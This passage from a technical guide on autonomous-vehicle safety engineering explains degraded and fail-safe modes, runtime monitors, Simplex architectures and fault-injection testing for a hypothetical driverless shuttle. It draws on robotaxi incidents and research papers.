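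A second Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), says an industry-wide review ended in late June and permits gradually resumed in some cities. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that by 3 August people could again order Apollo Go cars in three districts of Wuhan.

Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. On 5 September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, so other operators cannot tell whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

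A draft national safety standard, completed on 16 June, addresses the suspected cause. According to 凤凰网科技, it would require an automated driving system to respond sensibly by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails. A lost connection could then endanger traffic only if the car's own response also failed. These failures would still not be independent across a fleet, because every car runs the same software and one bug in that response could affect them all.

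## Designing partial functions that remain safe

Some failures will happen even if the integrator looks carefully for shared causes, so they have to decide in advance what the shuttle may still do after each one. It may continue in a degraded mode, for example by driving slowly to the next stop. When no degraded mode is safe, the shuttle tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked off the road.

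### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have several terms for what a system does after a fault, but they don't agree on the meanings. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) reviews how publications on vehicles use them. Some writers call a system "fail-operational" if it keeps full function after a fault, while others use the term for a system that keeps only enough function to reach a stop. A supplier that promises an integrator fail-operational brakes could mean either.

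Their own definitions depend on whether the system is still in a safe state, meaning one that poses no unreasonable risk, and on how much of its normal performance is left.

| Term | Safe state | What is left | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | The full function at normal performance or better | One of two power supplies fails and the other carries the whole load |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | The function, below normal performance | The shuttle drives on at a lower speed |
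| Fail-safe | Yes | No function, but a defined condition | The shuttle parks and stays there |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Anything from full function to none | The shuttle drives on at 8 m/s without a working sensor |

Each label applies to one combination of faults, not to the system in general. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors. If motor A fails, it switches to a state where it applies no force, so the motor itself is fail-safe. If motor B can then supply all the required force alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B is weaker but still strong enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

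To label a whole system, an engineer would need to know every possible combination of faults, which the researchers call "challenging to say the least". Even four modules that either work or don't can fail in 15 combinations. The definitions also assume that the specification is sufficient and that engineers have fully considered the technology's limits. They are therefore meant for broken parts, and the researchers leave functional insufficiencies to later work. The integrator can ask the same two questions when low sun blinds a healthy camera, but no fault code will indicate that the camera has become useless.

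### What the shuttle can still promise

The integrator works through the losses one at a time:

1. List what still works without the lost module.
2. Write down what the remaining modules can promise together.
3. Find the limits on speed, place and time that make the promise true.
4. If no limits are enough, plan a stop, and check the stop in the same way.

Take the loss of the camera. In normal operation, the radar may miss one pedestrian in 1,000, because the camera is looking for the same person. With the camera gone, nothing makes up for a miss, so the radar needs a much lower miss rate. Suppose supplier B can guarantee that lower rate only for people within 6 m. The shuttle then has to stop within 6 m:

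0.5v + v²/8 = 6, so v² + 4v − 48 = 0 and v = −2 + √52 ≈ 5.2 m/s.

This limit is about 19 km/h and leaves no margin. To keep a margin of 1 m, the integrator replaces the 6 with a 5, and the limit falls to 4.6 m/s.

A speed limit may not be enough. Suppose the route crosses a railway line 8 m wide and the shuttle is 6 m long. Before the shuttle enters the crossing, its sensors must confirm that the next 14 m are free, or it could get stuck on the tracks. The camera reaches 15 m but the radar only 6 m, so without its camera the shuttle has to stay off the crossing.

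The full table uses two more invented figures. By day, the camera detector alone meets the stricter miss rate up to 10 m, which limits the shuttle's speed to about 7.1 m/s. The shuttle also has a second brake, which a spring closes when the brake's current stops. This brake slows the shuttle at 2 m/s².

| Lost | Still working | Promise | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Radar, both brakes, remote link without images | The shuttle stops for anyone in its path within 6 m | 5.2 m/s; no level crossing; no "drive on" command; only to the next stop | Fail-degraded |
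| Radar | Camera, both brakes, remote link | By day, the shuttle stops for anyone in its path within 10 m | 7.1 m/s by day; after dark, same response as for the loss of both sensors | Fail-degraded by day |
| Camera and radar | Both brakes | The shuttle comes to rest within 12 m | Brake at once along the last path that was clear; stay there until a technician arrives | Fail-safe, if the place is safe |
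| Remote link | All driving functions | Normal driving wherever the shuttle needs no human decision | No new passengers; avoid roadworks; wait for help in a lay-by | Fail-degraded |
| Main brake | Spring brake, sensors, remote link | The shuttle comes to rest within 20 m | Brake at once and do not drive on | Fail-safe, if the next 20 m are clear |
| All electrical power | Spring brake | The shuttle comes to rest within about 20 m | The spring closes without a command | Fail-safe, if the next 20 m are clear |

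Until the integrator added the spring brake, nothing in the main-brake row could stop the shuttle. The fault tree had already identified the brake unit as a single point of failure. But the new brake only partly solves the problem. From 8 m/s, it needs 4 + 8²/(2 × 2) = 20 m, and the sensors reach only 15 m. If the main brake fails just as a person comes into range, the shuttle hits them at

√(8² − 2 × 2 × 11) = √20 ≈ 4.5 m/s.

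Changing mode after the failure cannot prevent this. The spring brake could fully replace the main brake only if the shuttle always stayed below about 6.8 m/s, even with everything working. Otherwise the integrator has to show that the main brake very rarely fails at that moment.

The promise is also weaker than it looks when both sensors fail, because stopping from 8 m/s takes 2.5 s, long enough for someone to walk 3.5 m into the path. Stolte and colleagues describe a better-equipped design from UNICARagil, a German research project. The main driving function supplies a normal path and an emergency path that has a maximum speed for each section. If the main function fails, a separate system called Safe Halt follows the emergency path and uses its own sensors to watch for obstacles. The part that chooses between the two paths has to be fail-operational, because both depend on it.

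Losing all electrical power disables the camera, radar, remote link and main brake together, so the table covers six of their 15 combinations. The integrator can't fill in the other nine by taking the strictest limit from each row. Suppose the shuttle may creep to the next stop on its spring brake, at up to 6.8 m/s. If the camera then fails too, the strictest single limit is the 5.2 m/s for the camera. But now a weaker brake has to stop the shuttle within a shorter range:

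0.5v + v²/4 = 6, so v = 4 m/s.

### A formally verified set of modes

*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) defines a set of modes for a car with two channels. The main channel does the normal driving. The safety channel has its own sensors, network and controller, and runs simpler software that can bring the car to a stop.

| Mode | What has gone wrong | What the car does | Next mode if more fails |
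|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nothing | The main channel drives | Detour, comfort stop or safe stop |
| Detour | A fault in the safety channel | The main channel drives to the nearest repair shop, with normal comfort | Emergency stop |
| Comfort stop | A fault in the main channel's sensors or driving functions, or the car has left its operating conditions | The safety channel pulls over gently | Safe stop or emergency stop |
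| Safe stop | A fault in the main controller or main network | The safety channel pulls over quickly or stops in the lane | None |
| Emergency stop | Faults in both channels | The main controller brakes as quickly as possible, without looking | None |

At the start of a safe stop, the safety channel cuts power to the main controller, which might otherwise keep sending arbitrary commands. Under the taxonomy, all three stops are fail-safe. Only the detour keeps the car driving, so the paper's title uses "fail-operational" in the looser sense.

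In one example, three faults occur in a row. A sensor of the main channel fails, and then the software that monitors the sensor fails before reporting the problem. The controller detects that the monitoring software has failed and shuts down the affected driving functions, and the safety channel begins a comfort stop. Then the safety controller fails, and the main controller makes an emergency stop.

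Fu and colleagues described every component as a state machine and used a program called mCRL2 to check every state the combined model could reach. They proved that the model never gets stuck and that exactly one fault-free component controls the car at any time. They also proved that the system always switches from the nominal, detour and comfort-stop modes to the right next mode when necessary. The final model had more than a billion states, and the checks took several days.

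An earlier version got stuck after the safety controller filled the main network with messages about a faulty sensor. The main controller then detected a fault in the safety controller and tried to order a detour, but the full network blocked its command. The check took more than ten days to find this problem, and road tests might never have found it. The same model had passed when the network could hold one or two waiting messages, and failed only when it could hold three. The researchers fixed the problem and proved the final model for three messages, so a designer who allows a fourth would have to run the proof again.

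The proof also depends on the generous assumptions that every fault is permanent and always detected by the system, that power and the safety channel's network never fail, and that mode changes are instantaneous. The model allows only fault combinations that leave some degraded mode available, and it counts the car as safe as soon as a safe stop or an emergency stop begins.

These assumptions leave out much of what makes the shuttle difficult. A detector that wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence may never trigger a change of mode. The integrator can use this kind of proof to check the mode-switching logic, which is hard to test by hand, but the proof cannot show that the shuttle will detect the failure or that it will stop somewhere safe.

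### The cost of redundancy

Backup functions also need computers to run on. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst, 2023) simulates a car in which ten control units run 40 applications, some critical, such as automated driving, and others non-critical, such as entertainment. With the usual "active redundancy", every critical application runs twice, on different units. The paper studies a scheme that needs less computing capacity, in which the second copy stays inactive and a non-critical application may use the computing time reserved for it. If a unit fails, the copy starts and the non-critical application loses that time.

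The ten units have 1,750 slots of computing time, and the 40 applications need 1,000 of them without backup, or 25 each on average. Running 30 critical applications twice takes the remaining 750. Sharing slots makes room for 35 critical applications. In a scenario with a balanced mix of applications, sharing cut the extra slots needed for redundancy by 80%. If 20 of the 40 applications were critical, for example, such a saving would reduce the extra slots from 500 to 100.

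The critical applications were as reliable as they were with active redundancy. The non-critical ones became less reliable, because the failure of a unit they don't run on can now shut them down. Their mean time to failure was up to 55.6% shorter than with active redundancy. That figure comes from a case with 30 critical applications, while the 80% saving comes from a different case.

Where the tasks ran also made a large difference. Weiss and colleagues first spread each application's five tasks over the computers at random. Grouping the tasks on as few computers as possible raised the mean time to failure of an application with no backup from about 25 to almost 100 simulation time units. This was longer than for critical applications that had a backup but randomly placed tasks. An integrator should therefore check how many computers a function depends on before adding a backup.

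The simulation covers control-unit failures that occur independently and at the same rate. A second copy of the same software doesn't help if a bug in that software caused the failure. Sharing computing time doesn't reduce the cost of a second radar or brake.

The integrator also has to check that a "non-critical" application stays non-critical in every mode. The shuttle's video stream to company D seems expendable during normal driving. But if the planner's computer fails and the backup planner takes the video's computing time, D's staff lose their view of the road just when the shuttle is likely to need their help.

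### When the fallback does the harm

Stopping after a failure can create new dangers. Stopped robotaxis delayed an ambulance in San Francisco, and other vehicles reportedly ran into stopped robotaxis in Wuhan. A car that pulls over before stopping avoids some of these problems, but it has to keep driving just when its information may be unreliable.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise had commissioned. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

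Cruise described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. After a collision, the software made the car either pull over or stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software misread the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over.

One of the reports found no hardware or software failure. The robotaxi had lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, and its own body mostly hid her from the lidar. The fallback therefore relied on a picture of the surroundings that had just proved wrong. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

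A much simpler check ended the dragging. One wheel spun because her body was holding the car back, and the software detected the slip and entered a degraded mode that brought the car gradually to a stop. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 30 m. The check only had to detect that the car was not moving as it should, without recognising a person.

Remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move off quickly.

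Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and changed the collision software so that the car would have stayed where it was. The integrator can go further and make the shuttle stay put by default after any contact. It would then move only with positive evidence that the space around and beneath it is empty, so a missed detection would no longer set it in motion. D's staff can't provide that evidence through a camera 2 m above the road, so the shuttle needs another sensor or somebody has to go and look. If the integrator made an exception for a shuttle standing on a railway line, the software would again have to decide whether to move after a collision, which is the decision Cruise's software got wrong. This is a good reason to choose a route without a level crossing.

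### Slower driving and narrower operating conditions

A lower speed helps the shuttle because it shortens the stopping distance, but it does not make every hazard safe. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. The perception system detected the hazard correctly, but the response was wrong because a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed.

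Waymo narrowed the operating conditions the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. It applied this interim remedy to all 3,791 driving systems in the recall and was still developing a final one when it filed the report on 6 May. TTNews reported that Waymo also temporarily suspended its service in San Antonio, where the incident happened.

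The restriction did not prevent further incidents. In late May 2026, Waymo paused its service in Dallas and five other cities after videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Waymo had previously thought it could fix the software without interrupting service. The cars should have stopped before entering the water rather than in it.

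Narrowing the operating conditions requires no new hardware, but the operator has to know in time when a place no longer meets them. A flash flood can cover a road that was dry when the car set off. The shuttle's daylight restriction has the same weakness because it depends on the headlamp sensor. The integrator should therefore record, for each limit, who or what detects that the shuttle is about to cross it, and how far ahead.

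### What the rules require of a minimal risk condition

Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" does not have to reduce risk to a minimum. Koopman notes that SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, describes a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Safety is outside the document's stated scope. Stolte and colleagues likewise conclude that a vehicle in a minimal risk condition is not necessarily in a safe state.

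New UN rules for automated driving systems address the question by considering the risk of the whole system. A UN forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements on 24 June 2026, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, has no mutual recognition.

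Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", have their safety processes audited and monitor the system's performance in use. Stolte and colleagues apply the same test of unreasonable risk to a safe state. Since the fallback is part of the system, the manufacturer's argument has to cover where and how the vehicle stops, not just that it stops.

In May 2026, the drafters also proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in at least one place, a table in an annex, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. "Mitigated" means only that the vehicle has reduced the risk.

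The regulation under the 1958 agreement, No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and will consider it adopted unless countries object within six months. A UN official expected it to take effect in January 2027. The regulation covers passenger vehicles of all sizes, so it would apply to the shuttle in countries that adopt it.

National rules are also still being developed. China has drafted a mandatory standard, which was going through approval in June, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says that the Chinese standards will add more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need that person within their operating conditions. One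 example is the draft requirement for a sensible response to lost communication, which followed the Wuhan outage. In the United States, the Cruise and Waymo cases led to recalls, which corrected the fallback only after it had failed on a public road.

The integrator therefore has to decide for each stretch of the route where the shuttle may stop, for how long, and who will fetch it, because these rules don't provide a list of acceptable stops. The acceptable time may range from an hour in a lay-by to less than a minute at the hospital's ambulance entrance.

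## Detecting a failure and switching in time

A degraded mode helps only if the shuttle detects the failure and finishes changing mode before it reaches anyone. Suppose the camera dies at 8 m/s, which means the shuttle has to slow to 5.2 m/s. The planner treats the camera as lost after 0.2 s without a report, takes 0.1 s to command braking, and the brakes take hold 0.2 s later. The shuttle covers 4 m in that half second and then slows at 4 m/s². The distance it travels above its safe speed is

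8 × 0.5 + (8² − 5.2²)/(2 × 4) ≈ 4 + 4.6 = 8.6 m.

The worst case is a pedestrian who comes within the camera's 15 m range just as the camera fails. The planner gets no camera report of this person, and the radar's stricter guarantee covers only the last 6 m. That leaves 9 m for slowing down, of which the shuttle uses 8.6 m. At 8 m/s, the shuttle covers the remaining 0.4 m in 0.05 s, so the brakes must engage within about 0.55 s of the failure. If the failure also destroys an image the detector was still processing, the pedestrian may already be closer than 15 m, leaving no margin.

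This deadline also limits the time between tests. In a safety document for its chips, Texas Instruments (2022) lets the system integrator decide how often to run a diagnostic test, based on limits such as how long the system can tolerate a fault. If the camera tests itself once a second, a failure could go undetected for 8 m of travel, nearly the whole distance available.

### The cost of false alarms

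Frequent checks shorten the delay but give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it does so in one check out of 100,000 and runs ten times a second. The shuttle then slows down needlessly every 10,000 s on average, or about every 2.8 hours, which is about five times in a 14-hour day. If the camera really fails once in 1,000 hours, there are about 360 false alarms for each real failure, and the staff will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

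The integrator could make the planner wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, a needless switch would then happen about once in 30 years. The real improvement is smaller, because spray or glare usually affects several images in a row. The second check also takes 0.1 s, in which the shuttle travels 0.8 m, twice the available margin. Lowering the normal speed to 7.8 m/s would make room for it:

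7.8 × 0.6 + (7.8² − 5.2²)/8 ≈ 8.9 m.

### What each kind of monitor can detect

| Monitor | Example in the shuttle | Detects | Does not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test | The camera's computer checks its memory and supply voltage | Total failures and many broken parts | A pedestrian missed by a detector with no fault |
| Plausibility check | The planner rejects an object that jumps 10 m between images | Impossible values, changing labels, objects that suddenly vanish | A wrong output that is physically possible, such as an empty road |
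| Comparison of sensors | The radar reports a person where the camera reports an empty road | Silent failures of one sensor | People whom both sensors miss |
| Detection of unfamiliar input | A second network compares each image with the training data | Snow, a dirty lens, a new kind of vehicle | Errors on ordinary images |

A monitor needs information from outside the module to detect a silent failure. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes a check that calculates the radar echoes a predicted object should produce, given its position, size and heading, and compares them with the echoes the radar received. This can expose a car reported in the wrong place but not a missed car, because without a predicted object there is nothing to calculate.

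Checking a model's outputs against each other leaves a similar gap. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares a driving model's planned path with the manoeuvre it describes in words. The two can agree even when both leave out the same pedestrian, so the monitor can miss the error.

Comparing sensors is the shuttle's best protection against silent failures, as long as the sensors do not fail from the same cause. But with only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. The shuttle can brake whenever either sensor reports a person, but this causes more false alarms.

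Monitors that check whether an input resembles the training data are an unreliable way to detect the remaining silent failures. As Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a model can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail on a familiar one. They distinguish these monitors from ones that check the operating conditions and ones that try to predict the model's errors.

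*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared monitors that detect unfamiliar input with one trained on examples of a detector's misses. Each monitor rejected images on which the detector might miss people, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of images. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people without a monitor. In the images left after rejection, it found only about 65% with the three methods for detecting unfamiliar input, but 84.5% with the monitor trained on its misses. That monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and treats a large difference as a warning.

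That is a clear improvement, but the detector still missed 15.5% of people in the images the monitor accepted. Some of those people may have been too far away to matter to a vehicle. The false-alarm rate is a bigger obstacle for the shuttle, because at ten images a second, 5% means one false alarm every two seconds. The monitor's output could still help select recordings for retraining, where a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of someone's time.

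### Rating the monitor and the reaction

FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR) rates how well a system detects and responds to failures during use. It comes from a 2019 handbook by VDA and its American counterpart, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG). SAE International (2021) added a version to its FMEA standard.

The team keeps the severity score but replaces the other two. As VDA explains, the frequency rating (F) covers how often the failure occurs during customer use, and the monitoring rating (M) covers how well the system can detect it and respond. The team also records two effects for each failure, one if the system doesn't react and a milder one if it does. The dead camera leads to a collision with a pedestrian in the first case and a slower ride to the next stop in the second.

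If M is 1, the best rating, the analysis uses the severity of the milder effect, according to Ansys, which sells software for these analyses. A failure that could kill someone is then listed in the table as a delay, so an assessor should examine the evidence for every M rating of 1 especially carefully.

The monitoring rating M is 10, "not effective", if there is no monitoring or if detection and response take longer than the fault tolerant time interval. In a list of corrections to the handbook, AIAG (2020) defines this interval as the minimum time between a fault and a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The handbook originally used the "fault handling time interval", which is the time the system takes to detect the fault and respond. Detection and response can never take longer than that interval, so an integrator with an uncorrected copy could accept a response that comes too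 late.

For the shuttle, the comparison looks like this:

| Failure | Monitor | Brakes take hold after | Monitoring rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera dead | No report for 0.2 s | 0.5 s | Better than 10; how much better depends on test results |
| Camera dead | Self-test once a second | Up to 1.3 s | 10 |
| Camera and radar both miss a pedestrian | None | Never | 10 |

As in any FMEA, someone has to think of the entry in the third row before anyone can rate it. For a learned component, both the frequency rating and the occurrence score change with the weather and the route.

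### A simple module that can take over

A Simplex arrangement has a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified backup, and a verified monitor that switches between them. The capable controller runs until the monitor finds that the controller's next command could be dangerous. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, in which the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The integrator can improve the capable controller without fully verifying it, because safety depends on the monitor and the backup.

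The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup can keep the system safe from that state onwards. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) requires the monitor to switch if the proposed command could make the system unsafe before the next check, or leave it in an unrecoverable state at that check.

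Suppose the shuttle's backup can only brake, and the brakes take hold 0.2 s after its command, then slow the shuttle at 4 m/s². From 8 m/s, the shuttle travels 1.6 m before the brakes take hold and 8 m while braking, so it needs 9.6 m to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the shuttle moves 0.8 m between checks, so the backup has to take over when a person is closer than 9.6 + 0.8 = 10.4 m. If the monitor used 9.6 m as its limit, the backup might not start until the person was 8.8 m away, and the shuttle would hit them at √(8² − 2 × 4 × 7.2) ≈ 2.5 m/s.

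*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines this arrangement with assume-guarantee contracts, so each module can have its own backup to ensure its contract is still met. For the shuttle, some of the contract lines would become checks that run while it drives.

The calculation assumes that the monitor knows where the person is. If it gets the distance from the learned detector, the backup won't brake for anyone the detector misses. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose verified layer has its own lidar detector. This detector uses geometry instead of learning, and it is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

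y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.04 and b = 0.1 m, the guarantee covers a child 0.9 m tall up to 20 m away, but a person lying on the ground, 0.3 m high, only up to 5 m. A shuttle with this lidar and the usual half-second delay would have to stay below about 4.6 m/s to be sure of stopping for the second person.

### What the verified layer may take from the learned one

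Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop for any nearby obstacle the learned layer has missed. It has no information about lanes, so it may also stop for a parked car beside the road. In Synergistic Simplex, the verified layer uses the lane boundaries from the learned layer. It brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. The verified layer can also send obstacle information to the planner, so that the planner can find a new path before the verified layer forces a stop.

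Safety standards normally forbid a verified function from depending on unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output, directly or through other modules. The verified layer must not use anything that feeds the learned obstacle detector, such as a shared preprocessing step, because one fault there could cause errors in both detectors.

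This condition is weaker than the independence a fault tree needs. Lane and obstacle detection can use the same images and still satisfy it, so glare could make both fail. The proof covers only cases where the detected lanes are correct. When both functions fail, the paper's formulas give different risks for the three designs. The example below assumes that a lane fault alone causes a dangerous action with probability 0.1, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9, and a lane fault misleads the verified layer with probability 0.5.

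| Design | Probability of a dangerous action when both functions fail |
|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 |
| Perception Simplex | 0.1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.51 |

With these values, the added risk is five times the risk of Perception Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but whether it is depends on how often the two functions fail together.

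Tests of the lane link in the CARLA simulator used stationary obstacles, clear daylight and no other traffic, with ten runs of each design per scenario. With a missed obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, while both Simplex designs stopped every time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex completed only one of its ten routes and Synergistic Simplex completed seven. The completed Synergistic Simplex runs took about 15 s, compared with 10.5 s for the learned system alone.

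The link back to the planner was tested in a different simulator, nuPlan, because the driving model in CARLA could not accept the instructions this link carries. In nuPlan, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 routes. No experiment combined the two links in one vehicle.

The results show that lane information can prevent needless stops, but the design isn't yet suitable for the shuttle. The proof assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, although it also holds for obstacles moving away. A pedestrian in the next lane can walk into the shuttle's path in a second or two, and releasing the throttle would not stop the shuttle in time.

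### Two perception paths in a test car

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different arrangement, in which the vehicle switches between two ways of perceiving its surroundings. The primary path runs several learned models at once, using different sensors. A voter excludes any model whose results deviate too far from the others, and the system combines the remaining results. The fallback path applies fixed rules to lidar data, grouping nearby points into clusters and matching them to simple shapes, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian.

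Two monitors control the switching. The Function Monitor compares the class, distance and size of objects reported by the learned models, using thresholds from the vehicle's hazard analysis. It compares them only within a "safe zone", calculated from speed, steering angle, braking distance and the car's dimensions, so that disagreements about distant objects raise no alarm. The Anomaly Monitor checks for objects or behaviour unlike the training data. If it finds any, the vehicle is supposed to switch to the rule-based path. Both monitors also start a recording for later retraining.

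The team tested the monitors separately in a car park, using a Volkswagen ID.3:

- They attached a poster of a car to a box. The camera model labelled it a truck, while the lidar model reported no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the Function Monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.
- A person lay in the car's path. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car again made an emergency stop. After the team retrained the perception model with the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm.

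These demonstrations provide no rates of missed failures or false alarms. The Function Monitor compared only two models, so it could not use a majority to identify which was wrong. Recognising the same scene after retraining is also little evidence of how the system would handle other people lying on other roads. Most importantly for a degraded mode, Aslam and colleagues did not validate the automatic switch to the fallback path, and the car simply stopped in both tests.

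The fallback also needs its own failure analysis. It relies on lidar, as one of the learned models does, so a lidar fault can affect both paths. Its rule for pedestrians may work better for someone standing than for someone lying down, and a person lying down triggered the alarm in the second test.

### Returning to normal operation

The integrator also has to decide when the shuttle may leave a degraded mode. If it returns to normal driving as soon as the alarm stops, it may switch back and forth repeatedly. Suppose it slows to 5 m/s when more than 20% of the camera's pixels are overexposed. On a road lined with trees, the reading could swing between 15% and 25% every second, making the shuttle keep braking and accelerating.

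One remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter limit for returning than for leaving. The shuttle might slow down above 20% but speed up only below 10%. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applies this to a Simplex arrangement. Its backup is safe as long as V(x), a measure that grows with the square of the deviation from the desired state, stays at or below a limit c. The capable controller gets control back only when

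V(x) ≤ αc, with α between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.5, the deviation must fall to about 71% of its limit. For example, if a shuttle's backup can handle a sideways deviation of 0.4 m, it would bring the shuttle within 0.28 m of the lane's centre before handing over.

The other remedy is a minimum time in the degraded mode. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses such a "dwell time" because rapid switching can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. The integrator could require ten seconds below 10% overexposure before the shuttle speeds up. Covering those 50 m at 5 m/s instead of 8 m/s adds about 4 s to the trip. The shuttle should still switch to the slower mode immediately, because a delay uses up distance it needs to stop.

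Glare passes, so the shuttle can recover from it automatically, but a camera that fails and comes back may have a loose connector. Before the shuttle leaves the degraded mode, the planner should check for several seconds that the camera's reports are current and consistent with the radar's. After a second failure on the same day, the shuttle should stay in the degraded mode until a technician has inspected it.

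In the Connected Dependability Cage, a remote operator who has taken over must confirm that the problem is solved before the vehicle resumes responsibility. Company D could do the same, but every confirmation adds to a queue that can already become too long in a blackout. The integrator should therefore require confirmation only when the shuttle's own sensors cannot verify that the failure has ended.

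## Testing the assembled system, and testing again after a change

The FMEA table, the degraded modes and the monitors all depend on predictions of what the shuttle will do after a failure. The integrator checks these predictions by fault injection, causing each listed failure on purpose and comparing the result with its row in the table. If they differ, either the shuttle or the row is wrong.

The tests start in simulation, where a collision does no harm and the integrator can repeat a failure at every point of the route. They continue with the shuttle's real computers connected to a simulated street, and finish on a closed track with a soft dummy. The later tests cover fewer cases but include real delays and wiring.

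Fault injection also lets the integrator test rare failures without waiting for them to happen. The shuttle's camera fails about once in 1,000 hours. If the integrator causes this failure 300 times in varied situations and the shuttle always responds correctly, the integrator can be 95% confident that the shuttle responds wrongly in fewer than 1% of such situations. A camera failure followed by a wrong response should then occur less than once in 100,000 hours, provided that the injected failures and the test situations resemble the real ones.

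### A test plan for three failures

| Failure | How to cause it | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Dead camera | Cut the camera's power at 8 m/s, just as a dummy comes within 15 m | The brakes take hold within 0.55 s; the shuttle slows to 5.2 m/s within 9 m, stops short of the dummy and refuses any "drive on" command |
| Late radar | By day, hold back every radar report by 400 ms without changing its time stamp | The planner treats the radar as lost within 0.2 s; the shuttle slows to 7.1 m/s and stops short of a dummy that the camera first reports at 10 m |
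| Misperception | Delete the dummy from the detector's reports before they reach the planner, for one image, for five, and then throughout | The shuttle stops on the radar's report alone, and the brakes never release while the dummy is in the path |

The late-radar test should also include a dummy that the camera misses. The FMEA row for this case predicts a collision at 1.3 m/s if the planner acts on the late report. But the response listed in that row is to discard old reports, and a planner that does this never brakes and hits the dummy at 7.1 m/s. The integrator should correct the row so that the planner still brakes for a person in a late report but no longer treats such a report as evidence that the road is clear.

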